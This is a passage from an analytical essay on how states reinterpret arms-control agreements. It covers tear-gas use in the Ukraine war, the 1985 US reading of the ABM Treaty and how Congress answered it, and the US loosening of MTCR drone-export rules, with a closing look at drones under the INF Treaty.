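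Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent of the Novichok group. The OPCW confirmed the type but noted that this compound was not on the schedules. Chemists can alter a molecule faster than states can list it, even by the simplified procedure. The listing still required states to declare any work on the agents it named. It was also a rare text on which Russia and its accusers could agree, partly because adding a chemical did not require anyone to accept blame for using it.

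### Tear gas in the Ukrainian trenches

The war in Ukraine has led to thousands of allegations under Article I(5). The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* reports that a Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW that such munitions are dropped from drones to force soldiers out of their shelters. American troops used CS in Vietnam for the same purpose, but a small drone can now drop a single grenade into a trench.

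OPCW experts have visited at Ukraine's request and reported three times. The OPCW (2024) confirmed CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. The OPCW (2025) found it again in grenades from an observation post and a resting position. The fullest account, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), covers an incident near the village of Mariivka on 28 February 2025. Ukrainian border guards intercepted the video signal of an approaching drone and shot it down about 30 metres from their position. They found two gas grenades beside its burnt remains. The OPCW team checked the time stamps on photographs and messages, interviewed six people separately and sent split samples to two laboratories. Both grenades contained CS or its by-products, and the laboratories found traces of CS on the drone's frame.

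Ukrainian investigators collected these samples the day after the incident. The OPCW judged that the investigators had handled the samples properly, but its own experts did not see the grenades where they fell. The OPCW also did not say who was responsible, because the origin of the grenades was outside its mandate, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

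Ukraine tried to fill that gap with its own investigation of an attack in September 2024. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first inquiry to link CS to the Russian military. The evidence included a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that showed a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. In November 2026 Ukrainian authorities named a Russian colonel, Petro Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered such attacks and that Russian forces dropped at least seven CS grenades on one border unit, according to h.ua's *Підозра полковнику РФ через застосування хімічної зброї на Дніпропетровщині* (2026). Ukraine counts more than 14,000 cases involving riot control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022, but the OPCW has not checked them case by case. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to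 halt alleged use* (2026) reports that officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

Russia denies the accusations. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026) reports that Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in January and April 2026. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin. If either accusation is true, the breach is more serious than one involving CS, because chloropicrin is on Schedule 3 and so cannot be a riot control agent.

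### Practice, treaty and vote

Practice alone never settled what "other gases" meant. Governments that used tear gas adopted readings that allowed it, other governments rejected those readings, and the Protocol had no regular conference at which they might have agreed. Britain's 1970 statement weakened the closest thing the parties had to a common reading. Ford's order did more to limit the use of tear gas than any of the legal arguments, but it applied only to US forces.

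The 1993 treaty replaced the disputed words with an express ban on using tear gas as a method of warfare, and governments now defend their conduct differently. In 1965 American officials admitted using tear gas in Vietnam and called it lawful. Russia denies using it and accuses Ukraine of doing so, which confirms the rule under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*. The treaty has evidently not stopped the use of tear gas grenades, but it has given other states grounds to punish Russia in small ways. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Such a treaty is also hard to negotiate. The talks took more than a decade, and the negotiators agreed on police use only by leaving the wording vague.

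The 2021 vote was more precise than the treaty and much easier to obtain than an amendment, but it was weakest against the state whose conduct had prompted it. Voting also reduces goodwill among members. CBW Events reports that this had already happened in June 2018, when they voted to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons, and that a review conference that November ended without an agreed report. The 2021 vote did have one lasting legal effect. After 2002, Russia might have argued that other governments had accepted sedative aerosols by their silence, but 85 states are now on record against police use of them.

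## Lasers in space and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1970 Britain declared that the Geneva Protocol did not cover CS tear gas, reinterpreting a treaty that had dozens of other parties but no regular meeting at which they could challenge the change. In October 1985 the United States reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had only one other party, the Soviet Union. For thirteen years both countries had treated the treaty as a ban on testing missile defences in space, whatever the technology, but the Reagan administration now said that it allowed tests of lasers there. The Soviet Union rejected this reading, Congress restricted testing, and the Clinton administration dropped the new reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

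### What the treaty limited

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. A large defence could speed up the arms race, because the other side would build more warheads to get past it. Early Soviet defences were already one reason the United States decided to put several warheads on each missile. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2.

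The ABM Treaty (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against ballistic missiles. Article III allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, while the United States chose a site in North Dakota and soon shut it down.

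Two provisions bore on weapons that nobody had yet built:

- Article V obliged each party "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Agreed Statement D dealt with systems "based on other physical principles". If such systems "are created in the future", with components that could replace interceptor missiles, launchers or radars, the parties would discuss specific limits and agree on them through the amendment procedure.

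*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) lists Statement D as one of seven that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day the treaty was signed. Article II of the treaty defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The American argument of 1985 depended on the words "currently consisting of".

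### A commission that met in private

Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met to discuss complaints, ambiguous situations and possible amendments. They met in private, so either government could change its behaviour without admitting a breach.

One problem the two sides settled concerned air defences. Article VI forbade them to test air-defence missiles and radars "in an ABM mode", but the treaty did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the American delegation had offered examples, such as a radar that measures a strategic missile's re-entry, but the Soviet side had not adopted them. American intelligence later observed a Soviet air-defence radar apparently tracking strategic missiles during tests, and the United States raised the matter in the commission in 1975. Soviet officials denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped,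 and in 1978 the two sides completed an agreed statement on what counted as testing in an ABM mode. The statement was a subsequent agreement in the Vienna Convention's sense, and neither legislature had to vote on it.

### The case for testing lasers in orbit

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" to its critics, included research on laser and particle-beam weapons. Some of these weapons would have to be in orbit to hit Soviet missiles in the few minutes before the warheads and decoys separated.

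The need for a new reading of the treaty came before the legal argument for one. Under the traditional, narrow reading, engineers could do laboratory research and test fixed ground-based lasers, but they could not test a complete weapon in space. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Weighing the Evidence* (1987) that space-based rockets could not undergo realistic tests and that airborne sensors had to stay below full performance. Reagan told reporters, in remarks quoted by the National Security Archive, that his administration saw a time coming when the narrow reading would hinder it as SDI advanced.

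Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read the list of components in Article II as complete, so that an ABM system meant only interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and Article V banned only those from space. That left lasers covered only by Agreed Statement D. Because the statement envisages that the parties might "create" new systems, Sofaer concluded that they could develop and test them, and needed each other's agreement only to deploy them. He also argued that the traditional reading made the statement redundant, because if lasers were ABM systems, Article III already banned deploying them outside the permitted limits.

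| Weapon | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interceptor missile at a fixed site on land | Testing allowed; deployment within Article III limits | Same |
| Interceptor missile in orbit | No development, testing or deployment | Same |
| Laser at a fixed site on land | Testing allowed; deployment only by agreement | Same |
| Laser in orbit | No development, testing or deployment | Testing allowed; deployment only by agreement |

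Sofaer's other main source was the secret American record of the negotiations. Nixon had instructed the delegation to seek a ban on developing and testing mobile defences of every kind. Sofaer argued that the Soviet negotiators had resisted limits on technologies that nobody could describe and had accepted only Statement D. Paul Nitze, a member of the 1972 delegation now advising Reagan, agreed. "The Soviets did not bind themselves to the narrow view," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* (1987). This contradicted Moscow's own account of what it had agreed to.

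Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced the new reading on a television programme on 6 October 1985. He said that the treaty approved development and testing involving "new physical concepts" and ruled out only deployment. The next day Nitze told McFarlane, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* (1985), that the change was premature. He argued that the traditional interpretation left enough room for SDI's planned five-year, $26 billion programme, so it made no sense to start a fight with Congress, the allies and Moscow over freedom that nobody would use for some time.

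After NATO allies protested, the administration partly retreated. Reagan's directive of 11 October, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), called the broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within the restrictive one. It described the question of where the boundaries lay as "moot".

### What the negotiators and governments had said

Every senior American negotiator of the treaty except Nitze rejected the new reading. Their account of the talks, much of which the government later declassified, differs from Sofaer's. In September 1971 the American delegate Sidney Graybeal asked Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, about the draft of Article V, and Karpov agreed that it meant "any type of present or future components".

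In December 1971 the Soviet side wanted to connect the definition and the list with "namely" or "consisting of". Raymond Garthoff, an American delegate, reminded them that both sides expected future systems and suggested "currently consisting of". The Soviet negotiators accepted the next day. They told the Americans that some of the Soviet delegation had strongly objected, which would make little sense if the word "currently" changed nothing.

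Statement D was not redundant when the two sides wrote it, because they settled it before they finished Article III. This answers Sofaer's point about redundancy, which is the best part of the case for the broad reading. Statement D also establishes that a new device becomes a limited component when it can substitute for a missile, launcher or radar, but not when it merely helps a radar.

After 1972, American officials consistently repeated the traditional reading. In their annual arms control reports to Congress from 1979 to 1985, they stated that the ban on space-based systems applied to beam weapons. Sofaer accepted that the United States had taken this position with the Soviet Union until 1985. In 1976, during talks on another treaty, an American negotiator proposed using the word "currently" as the ABM Treaty does. Karpov replied that the word suited the ABM Treaty because of its unlimited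 duration. The International Court of Justice later applied similar reasoning to the word "comercio" in a treaty on the San Juan River.

Soviet evidence from before 1983 is otherwise thin. The Soviet Union tested no space lasers against missiles, but it may have had none to test. Its clearest public statements came after Reagan's speech, when it had an obvious interest in limiting SDI, but before the United States changed its interpretation. In April 1983 a Soviet general said that Article V banned laser and beam defences in space. In June 1985, four months before McFarlane's broadcast, *Pravda* printed an article by Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, setting out the traditional reading article by article.

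### Which reading Article 31 supports

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, the broad reading has some support in the text, because "created" can include testing. According to its opening words, however, Statement D is meant to ensure that the parties respect the deployment limits in Article III. Those limits concern fixed sites on land, where testing was already lawful, so the statement can refer to "created" systems without cancelling Article V. The statement also calls the new devices "ABM systems", the same term that Article V uses.

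The treaty's purpose also supports the traditional reading. The parties wanted to stop either side from preparing a nationwide defence that it could deploy quickly, but under the broad reading a government could put any number of lasers into orbit and call them tests. Subsequent practice, which is easy to establish when a treaty has only two parties, confirms the traditional reading, because both governments had stated it and neither had contradicted the other.

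Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters turn to the negotiating record last. The Reagan administration started with the record and finished its study of subsequent practice almost two years after announcing its conclusion. The record was an American collection of cables and notes that the Soviet Union had never approved. One senator wrote in the New York Review of Books that both sides in Washington had used the record and that this had "resolved nothing".

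The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation reflect customary international law, although Nitze doubted that the Convention should decide the matter because the United States had never ratified it. His recollection of the negotiations deserves more weight than this doubt. He later wrote that the American delegation had tried and failed to ban substitutes for the listed components, and that Statement D was the compromise. His account may be accurate for the deployment of fixed systems, since Soviet objections had concentrated there, but it does not explain why Karpov said that Article V covered future components in space.

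### A weapon that neither reading allowed

SDI's most advanced space weapon was a small rocket, not a laser. The Pentagon hoped to put these rockets into orbit, where they would destroy missiles by colliding with them, and in early 1987 it wanted to add a test of them to Delta 181, an experiment planned for the following year. In a second *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* (1987), Nitze went through the judgments that lawyers would have to make. Article V banned testing the rocket in space if it was an ABM interceptor missile, and Article VI banned testing it against strategic missiles if it was some other missile.

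To get around this, the Pentagon argued that infrared and ultraviolet homing made the rocket a system based on other physical principles. Nitze pointed out that the United States was working on an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972 and that nobody had thought it exempt. Systems that combined old and new parts had come up in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1977, but the American side had chosen not to press for an answer.

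Some officials then argued that one new component would exempt a whole system from the treaty's limits. Nitze asked whether the United States would accept this argument if the Soviets fitted new guidance to Galosh, the system that defended Moscow, and then ignored the limits on all its parts. He wrote that common sense suggested it would not. The space lasers that the broad reading did cover were still many years from a full test.

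The traditional reading was also unclear in places. In 1986 the United States deliberately crashed two of its spacecraft into each other in Delta 180, an experiment the Pentagon had designed to comply with that reading. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1987 that the treaty needed periodic updating as technology changed. It added that, on a stricter view of the treaty's terms, many SDI tests already used components with ABM capabilities.

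The new reading also weakened an American complaint. The Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from its borders, although Article VI allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet government said that the radar tracked objects in space, which Agreed Statement F allowed. Nitze had warned in 1985 that the American case relied on reading Statement F in light of the whole treaty, while the new reading took Statement D largely by itself. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 to call the radar a clear violation, according to a presidential message in the Reagan Library (1987). By 1988 Reagan's advisers were divided over whether to declare it a "material breach". Powell told him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1988) that doing so would give a legal ground for ending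 the treaty. Reagan did not declare one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

### Nunn's review and the money for tests

Because a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, senators objected that Reagan was changing what the Senate had approved. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) described how a bipartisan group spent months getting the secret negotiating record from the executive branch.

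In March 1987 Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, published a three-part review of the ratification debate, the parties' later practice and the negotiating record. He concluded that the administration was wrong on all three. The ratification debate provided the clearest evidence. In 1972 the Secretary of Defense had told senators in writing that the ban on developing and testing space-based systems applied to lasers. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, opposed it partly for that reason.

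Sofaer's first study had left out the Secretary's answer, and Sofaer conceded that the work on ratification was "incomplete". Nunn also conceded that the negotiating record contained "some ambiguities", but said they were too small to show that Nixon's officials had privately agreed one thing with Moscow and told the Senate another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* (1987).

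In May Sofaer produced a new 300-page study that upheld the broad reading and concluded that officials had misled the Senate in 1972. He also argued that what officials tell senators binds a later president only under strict conditions. Nunn replied that senators would then have to write every important explanation into their consent, which would make treaties unmanageable.

Congress controlled the budget, so it could limit tests without winning the legal argument. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin proposed to bar tests that went beyond the traditional reading unless Congress approved them. Republicans blocked the defence bill for four months, and in September 1987 the Senate adopted the limit by 58 votes to 38, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of 'Star Wars' System* (1987). Reagan threatened a veto. In November the two sides settled on a law that confined the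 coming year's tests to those the administration had already planned but did not require the administration to endorse the traditional reading. The law authorized $3.9 billion for SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved* (1987), compared with the $5.7 billion Reagan had requested. Congress renewed the limit in the following years.

The Senate then tried to prevent another such reinterpretation. In May 1988, when it approved a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, it attached the Biden Condition, named after Senator Joseph Biden. This required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate consented. The United States could adopt a different interpretation only with the Senate's consent or through a new statute. Reagan objected that the condition apparently sought to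 change the law of treaty interpretation (Reagan Library, 1988). The condition applied only inside the United States, and it could not cover arrangements on which the Senate had never voted, such as the missile export guidelines that the United States later reinterpreted for drones.

The broad reading failed mainly because, in 1985, only the United States wanted the rule loosened. Aircraft, by contrast, had made explosive bullets useful to every major army at about the same time. Moscow called the reinterpretation a deliberate deceit and for nearly four years refused to conclude a treaty on long-range missiles unless Washington returned to the old reading. Nazarkin (2024), a Soviet negotiator, names missile defence as the main reason the 1985 and 1986 summits produced no agreement. The legal dispute only partly explains this, since in 1986 Gorbachev demanded that SDI stay in the laboratory,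 a stricter limit than the treaty imposed.

SDI may still have helped Reagan. Some people in Washington believed that Soviet anxiety about it had produced concessions on other missiles. But the anxiety came from the programme, which continued under the traditional reading of the treaty.

### The 1997 agreements and the American withdrawal

The first Bush administration kept the broad reading as official policy but never used it. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the traditional reading was correct. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and planners worried more about shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War.

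The treaty did not limit defences against such missiles, known as theatre missiles, as long as they could not also stop strategic ones. Article VI banned giving them that ability but did not say where strategic began. Delegates to the Standing Consultative Commission spent nearly four years negotiating a boundary, and ministers signed the results in New York in September 1997:

- An interceptor that flew at no more than 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres.
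- The same limits on test targets applied to faster interceptors, and the parties banned theatre interceptors in space. They did not agree that the faster interceptors complied in other respects, so each government had to judge its own.
- Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took the Soviet Union's place in the treaty.

The speed limits were a sensible way to draw the line, because each side could measure test flights with its own radars and satellites. In principle the agreements could have updated the treaty in the way that the 1978 statement had. The Clinton administration had planned to sign them without asking the Senate. *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM Treaty* (Spring, 1997) argued that they changed the treaty and so required the Senate's consent under a 1994 law. *The Senate's Right to Approve ABM Treaty Changes Must Be Upheld* (Spring and Moore, 1997)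 called the move from one partner to four a substantive change in itself. In May 1997 the Senate made its approval of a change to another arms treaty conditional on a vote on the new partners.

Clinton accepted the condition but never submitted the agreements, because Republican opponents of the ABM Treaty would probably have used the vote to end it. Russia ratified the agreements in 2000, but they never took effect. Senators had defended the treaty in 1987 by insisting that a president could not change its meaning without the Senate, and ten years later other senators used the same principle to block an update that both governments wanted.

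By then many in Congress wanted to defend the whole country against a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. They had in mind ground-based interceptor missiles, which every reading of the treaty covered. Article I also banned a national defence outright, so no interpretation of "currently" could make such a defence legal. President George W. Bush proposed that Russia join the United States in moving beyond the treaty, but President Putin declined.

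Article XV allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and to terrorists. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on long-range land-based missiles.

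## Armed drones under two missile agreements

The Senate attached the Biden Condition to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. Eight months before the signing, the United States and six allies had announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of political commitments to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Unlike the INF Treaty, the MTCR is not legally binding. No air force relied on armed drones at the time, but both agreements were worded broadly enough that they might cover them. The United States accepted that the MTCR covered its large drones, and reinterpreted the arrangement in 2020 and 2025 so that it could sell more of them. It denied that the INF Treaty covered them, and Russia disputed this until the treaty ended in 2019.

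### Why a missile rule covers drones

The strictest MTCR controls apply to Category I, which includes any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints an account of where these figures came from. In June 1983 a Pentagon working group tried to define a "nuclear-capable" missile. A staff member at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles to spread. A missile based well behind the front line there would need to fly about 300 kilometres to hit useful targets on the other side.

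The MTCR guidelines commit members to "particular restraint" with Category I items, whatever their purpose, and to "a strong presumption to deny such transfers" (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members may still approve exports on "rare occasions", but they may never export a factory for making Category I systems. Category II includes many components, as well as drones with the same range as Category I systems but a smaller payload, and governments judge these exports case by case. The MTCR has 35 members and no means of enforcement, so each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws.

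The drafters took drones into account. The regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), lists "target and reconnaissance drones" in Category I beside cruise missiles. This made sense because a cruise missile is itself a small unmanned aircraft, and a buyer might turn a target drone into a missile by adding a warhead. The test therefore depends on a vehicle's payload and range, not its intended purpose.

The drafters did not foresee the American MQ-9 Reaper. A crew on the ground flies it by satellite link, unlike the autonomous weapons that governments now debate separately. It is reusable, can stay in the air for more than a day, and can carry about 1,700 kilograms of sensors, bombs and missiles. Its payload and range far exceed the Category I thresholds, although it is slow and easy to shoot down. The MTCR does not cover aircraft with a pilot on board, so the United States could sell a government F-16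 fighters, which are much faster and can carry a heavier bomb, while applying a presumption against selling the same government a Reaper.

### The talks that failed and the 800 km/h test

The United States first raised the problem with the other members in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed treating drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The proposal defined cruise missiles and excluded them, and it did not change the controls on factories.

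Christopher Ford, the US assistant secretary of state in charge of the talks, described how they failed in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He counted five meetings of technical experts, two of senior officials and two full plenaries, besides many bilateral discussions. The United States lowered the speed in its proposal to 700 kilometres per hour, to leave a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles, and removed stealth drones from it. Many members supported the change. But the members decide by consensus, and Ford complained that even a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block a reform indefinitely. He did not name the country, but Russia is a member and fits the description.

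In July 2020 the White House announced that President Trump would invoke "our national discretion" and apply the change to American exports alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the much larger Global Hawk reconnaissance drone among the aircraft affected. The policy used the original limit of 800 kilometres per hour, not the 700 that American negotiators had offered as a compromise. Ford explained that the lower limit was unnecessary because the national policy did not apply to cruise missiles.

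Ford said the policy was consistent with the letter and the spirit of the guidelines. He argued that a presumption nobody can overcome would be a prohibition, and that the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". He compared the rule to the presumption of innocence, which prosecutors regularly overcome. The text does allow exceptions, and the United States had already sold Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime.

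The comparison with criminal trials also shows a flaw in the argument. A prosecutor overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the 2020 policy treated the presumption against export as overcome for a whole class of aircraft before any buyer had applied. Officials still reviewed each sale, but they no longer started from a refusal, which is hard to reconcile with allowing exports only on "rare occasions". Ford also conceded that most participants had assumed the presumption was a plain prohibition. If the MTCR were a treaty, that shared assumption would count as evidence against his reading.

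### Drones as fighter jets

President Biden kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, he gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners. According to CSIS, the change applied to missiles as well as drones but kept the strong presumption of denial and the ban on exporting factories.

The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review requests for unmanned aircraft "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft" (quoted in Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Twelve days earlier, the department had told congressional committees that missile export controls "must keep pace with the speed and scope of technological developments". An official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the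 leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The department added that the MTCR remained an important part of national security policy.

The United States justified its two changes differently. In 2020 it accepted that a Reaper was a Category I item and claimed an exception, which on the reasoning in *Nicaragua* still acknowledges the rule. In 2025 it stopped treating the Reaper as an item covered by the presumption, although the regime's list still names drones. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) describes this change as a way to "sidestep" the arrangement. The 2025 announcement also referred to unmanned aircraft in general, without the speed test, although Ford had promised in 2020 that nothing would change for advanced combat drones.

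American regulations now treat drones inconsistently. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a Commerce Department rule that took effect in August 2026 eased exports of small drones by raising a flight-time limit from 30 minutes to three hours, but kept the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre threshold for the drones the department controls. The Commerce Department can therefore still apply missile controls to a heavy cargo drone, while the State Department reviews exports of armed Reapers as it does those of F-16s.

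Neither change needed a vote in Congress, and no other MTCR member had grounds for a legal claim. By contrast, when the Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty in 1985, the Soviet Union could refuse to conclude other treaties and the Senate could insist on the meaning it had approved. Congress can still block individual arms sales, but it never consented to the MTCR, so it cannot insist on an approved meaning.

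### What the United States has sold

The first reinterpretation had little visible effect in the Middle East for almost five years. In March 2025 the US government approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, to Qatar for up to $1.96 billion. Breaking Defense's *US greenlights potential $1.96 billion MQ-9B drone deal for Qatar* (2025) reported that it would be the manufacturer's first sale of the type in the region. The approval came six months before the second reinterpretation, so the 2020 policy was enough to permit it. CSIS blames the delay on the State Department's nonproliferation offices, which wrote the detailed guidance and added conditions.

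Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025, and Stone and Catchpole reported that the September change cleared the way for that sale. In November 2025 the president of General Atomics, which makes the drone, said talks with Saudi Arabia covered up to 130 MQ-9Bs and up to 200 Gambits, jet-powered drones designed to fight alongside crewed aircraft. Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia* describes the terms as still under review.

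By July 2026 customers had signed MQ-9B deals worth $12 billion, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. The reinterpretations did not produce all of these sales, because the buyers include Britain, which had bought such drones under the old reading. Other obstacles to sales remain. Kuramitsu cites a 2025 Reuters report that Washington was not supplying large drones to Ukraine because it feared that Russia might capture the technology.

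### How the other members responded

Other governments have said very little in public. The MTCR's discussions are confidential, and in 2025 its members did not hold their annual plenary because they could not agree on who should chair it. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported this in July 2026 and declared the EU's strong support for the MTCR, but its account of the regime in 2025 does not mention the American change.

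This silence is weak evidence that other members agree with the United States, because the meeting where they would normally have responded did not take place. Some had supported the 2018 proposal, and European governments that buy American drones had little reason to complain. Others may have objected in private.

EU governments have also acted without consensus, but to tighten controls. When disputes kept several export regimes from adding items to their control lists, some EU governments added the items to their national lists. In September 2025, a week before the American announcement, the EU adopted these controls for all its members. Because the MTCR guidelines set a minimum, a government can add its own controls without weakening the common standard, but it lowers that standard if it exempts its own products.

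### Correction or erosion

The American changes can be defended as a sensible correction. The figures were an estimate of what it took to deliver a crude nuclear bomb, and a propeller-driven drone is a poor way to deliver one when the buyer may already own fighter jets. According to the Congressional Research Service, studies by the research organization RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that buyers would convert drones into missiles. The United States also tried for more than two years to change the text by agreement before it acted alone.

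Supporters also say the old reading let less careful sellers take the market. According to press and expert reports, China and the United Arab Emirates export Category I drones, although the Emirati government told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that it neither made nor exported them. Neither country belongs to the MTCR, though China promised in 1992 to follow its guidelines. Saudi Arabia had mostly bought its drones from suppliers such as China and Turkey, according to The Washington Times (2025). Ford argued that an American sale at least comes with conditions on how the buyer may use the drone and a ban on passing it on.

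This argument is sound for the Gulf states but weaker elsewhere. The Washington Institute, which welcomed the 2025 change but asked for new safeguards, wrote that China, Turkey and others had "no such scruples". But Turkey is a member of the MTCR, and its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, which is below the Category I line. Turkish firms succeeded partly by building a cheap drone that the rules allowed, which American firms could also have done. Relaxing Category I also does little to help the United States compete with Iran. The two countries accounted for 86 per cent of recent military drone exports, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute data reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen 2026). Iran's Shahed attack drones carry a warhead far lighter than 500 kilograms, so they were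 never Category I items.

Those who see erosion worry most about precedent. In February 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimize relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles, since armies increasingly rely on those too. Seven years later the CSIS paper used the same argument to support that change. It calls the 2025 policy "wholly insufficient" and proposes a presumption of approval for long-range missile sales to close allies, if necessary outside the MTCR. A bill in Congress would end the presumption of denial for NATO members and several other allies.

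Other members could also copy the method. Russia could declare that its own drones or missiles belong in a different category, and an American objection would carry little weight. The MTCR depends on members giving up sales that their competitors might make. Under its "no undercut" rule, each member refuses an export that another has refused, which works only if they classify items the same way. CSIS wants to keep that rule while changing the presumption, but members will have trouble applying it if they no longer agree on what to refuse.

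So far the erosion has come mostly from the United States. No other member is publicly known to have announced a similar reinterpretation, and China has recently tightened some of its controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry revised its rules on drones, including aircraft that can fly for three hours, citing its non-proliferation commitments. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen 2026) reports that the ministry also simplified exports of products now common in civilian use. Ukraine welcomed the new controls, which cover parts that Russia uses to build and operate its Shahed-type drones, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). China has its own motives for restraint and may not maintain it, but one would not expect it to tighten controls if the American example had already persuaded other suppliers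 to drop their limits.

On this evidence, the 2020 policy was mainly a correction. It had a measurable limit, did not change the treatment of cruise missiles, and followed a real attempt to reach agreement. The 2025 policy is harder to defend as a correction, because the United States dropped the speed test that separated slow drones from missiles and gave market share as a main reason. The case would have been more convincing if it had kept the test and told the other members which drones it would still refuse to export by default.

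### The same drones under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty restricted missile ownership rather than sales. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and never to build more. The Americans gave up their Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, and the Soviets gave up several types including the SS-20, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

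Article II defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by "aerodynamic lift" for most of its flight (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban applied if the vehicle took off from the ground and delivered weapons. Russia charged that American armed drones met every part of this definition. A Reaper is unmanned, has an engine and wings, carries weapons, and can fly much further than 500 kilometres from a runway. The United States answered that a drone is an aircraft, which returns and lands, while a missile flies one way.

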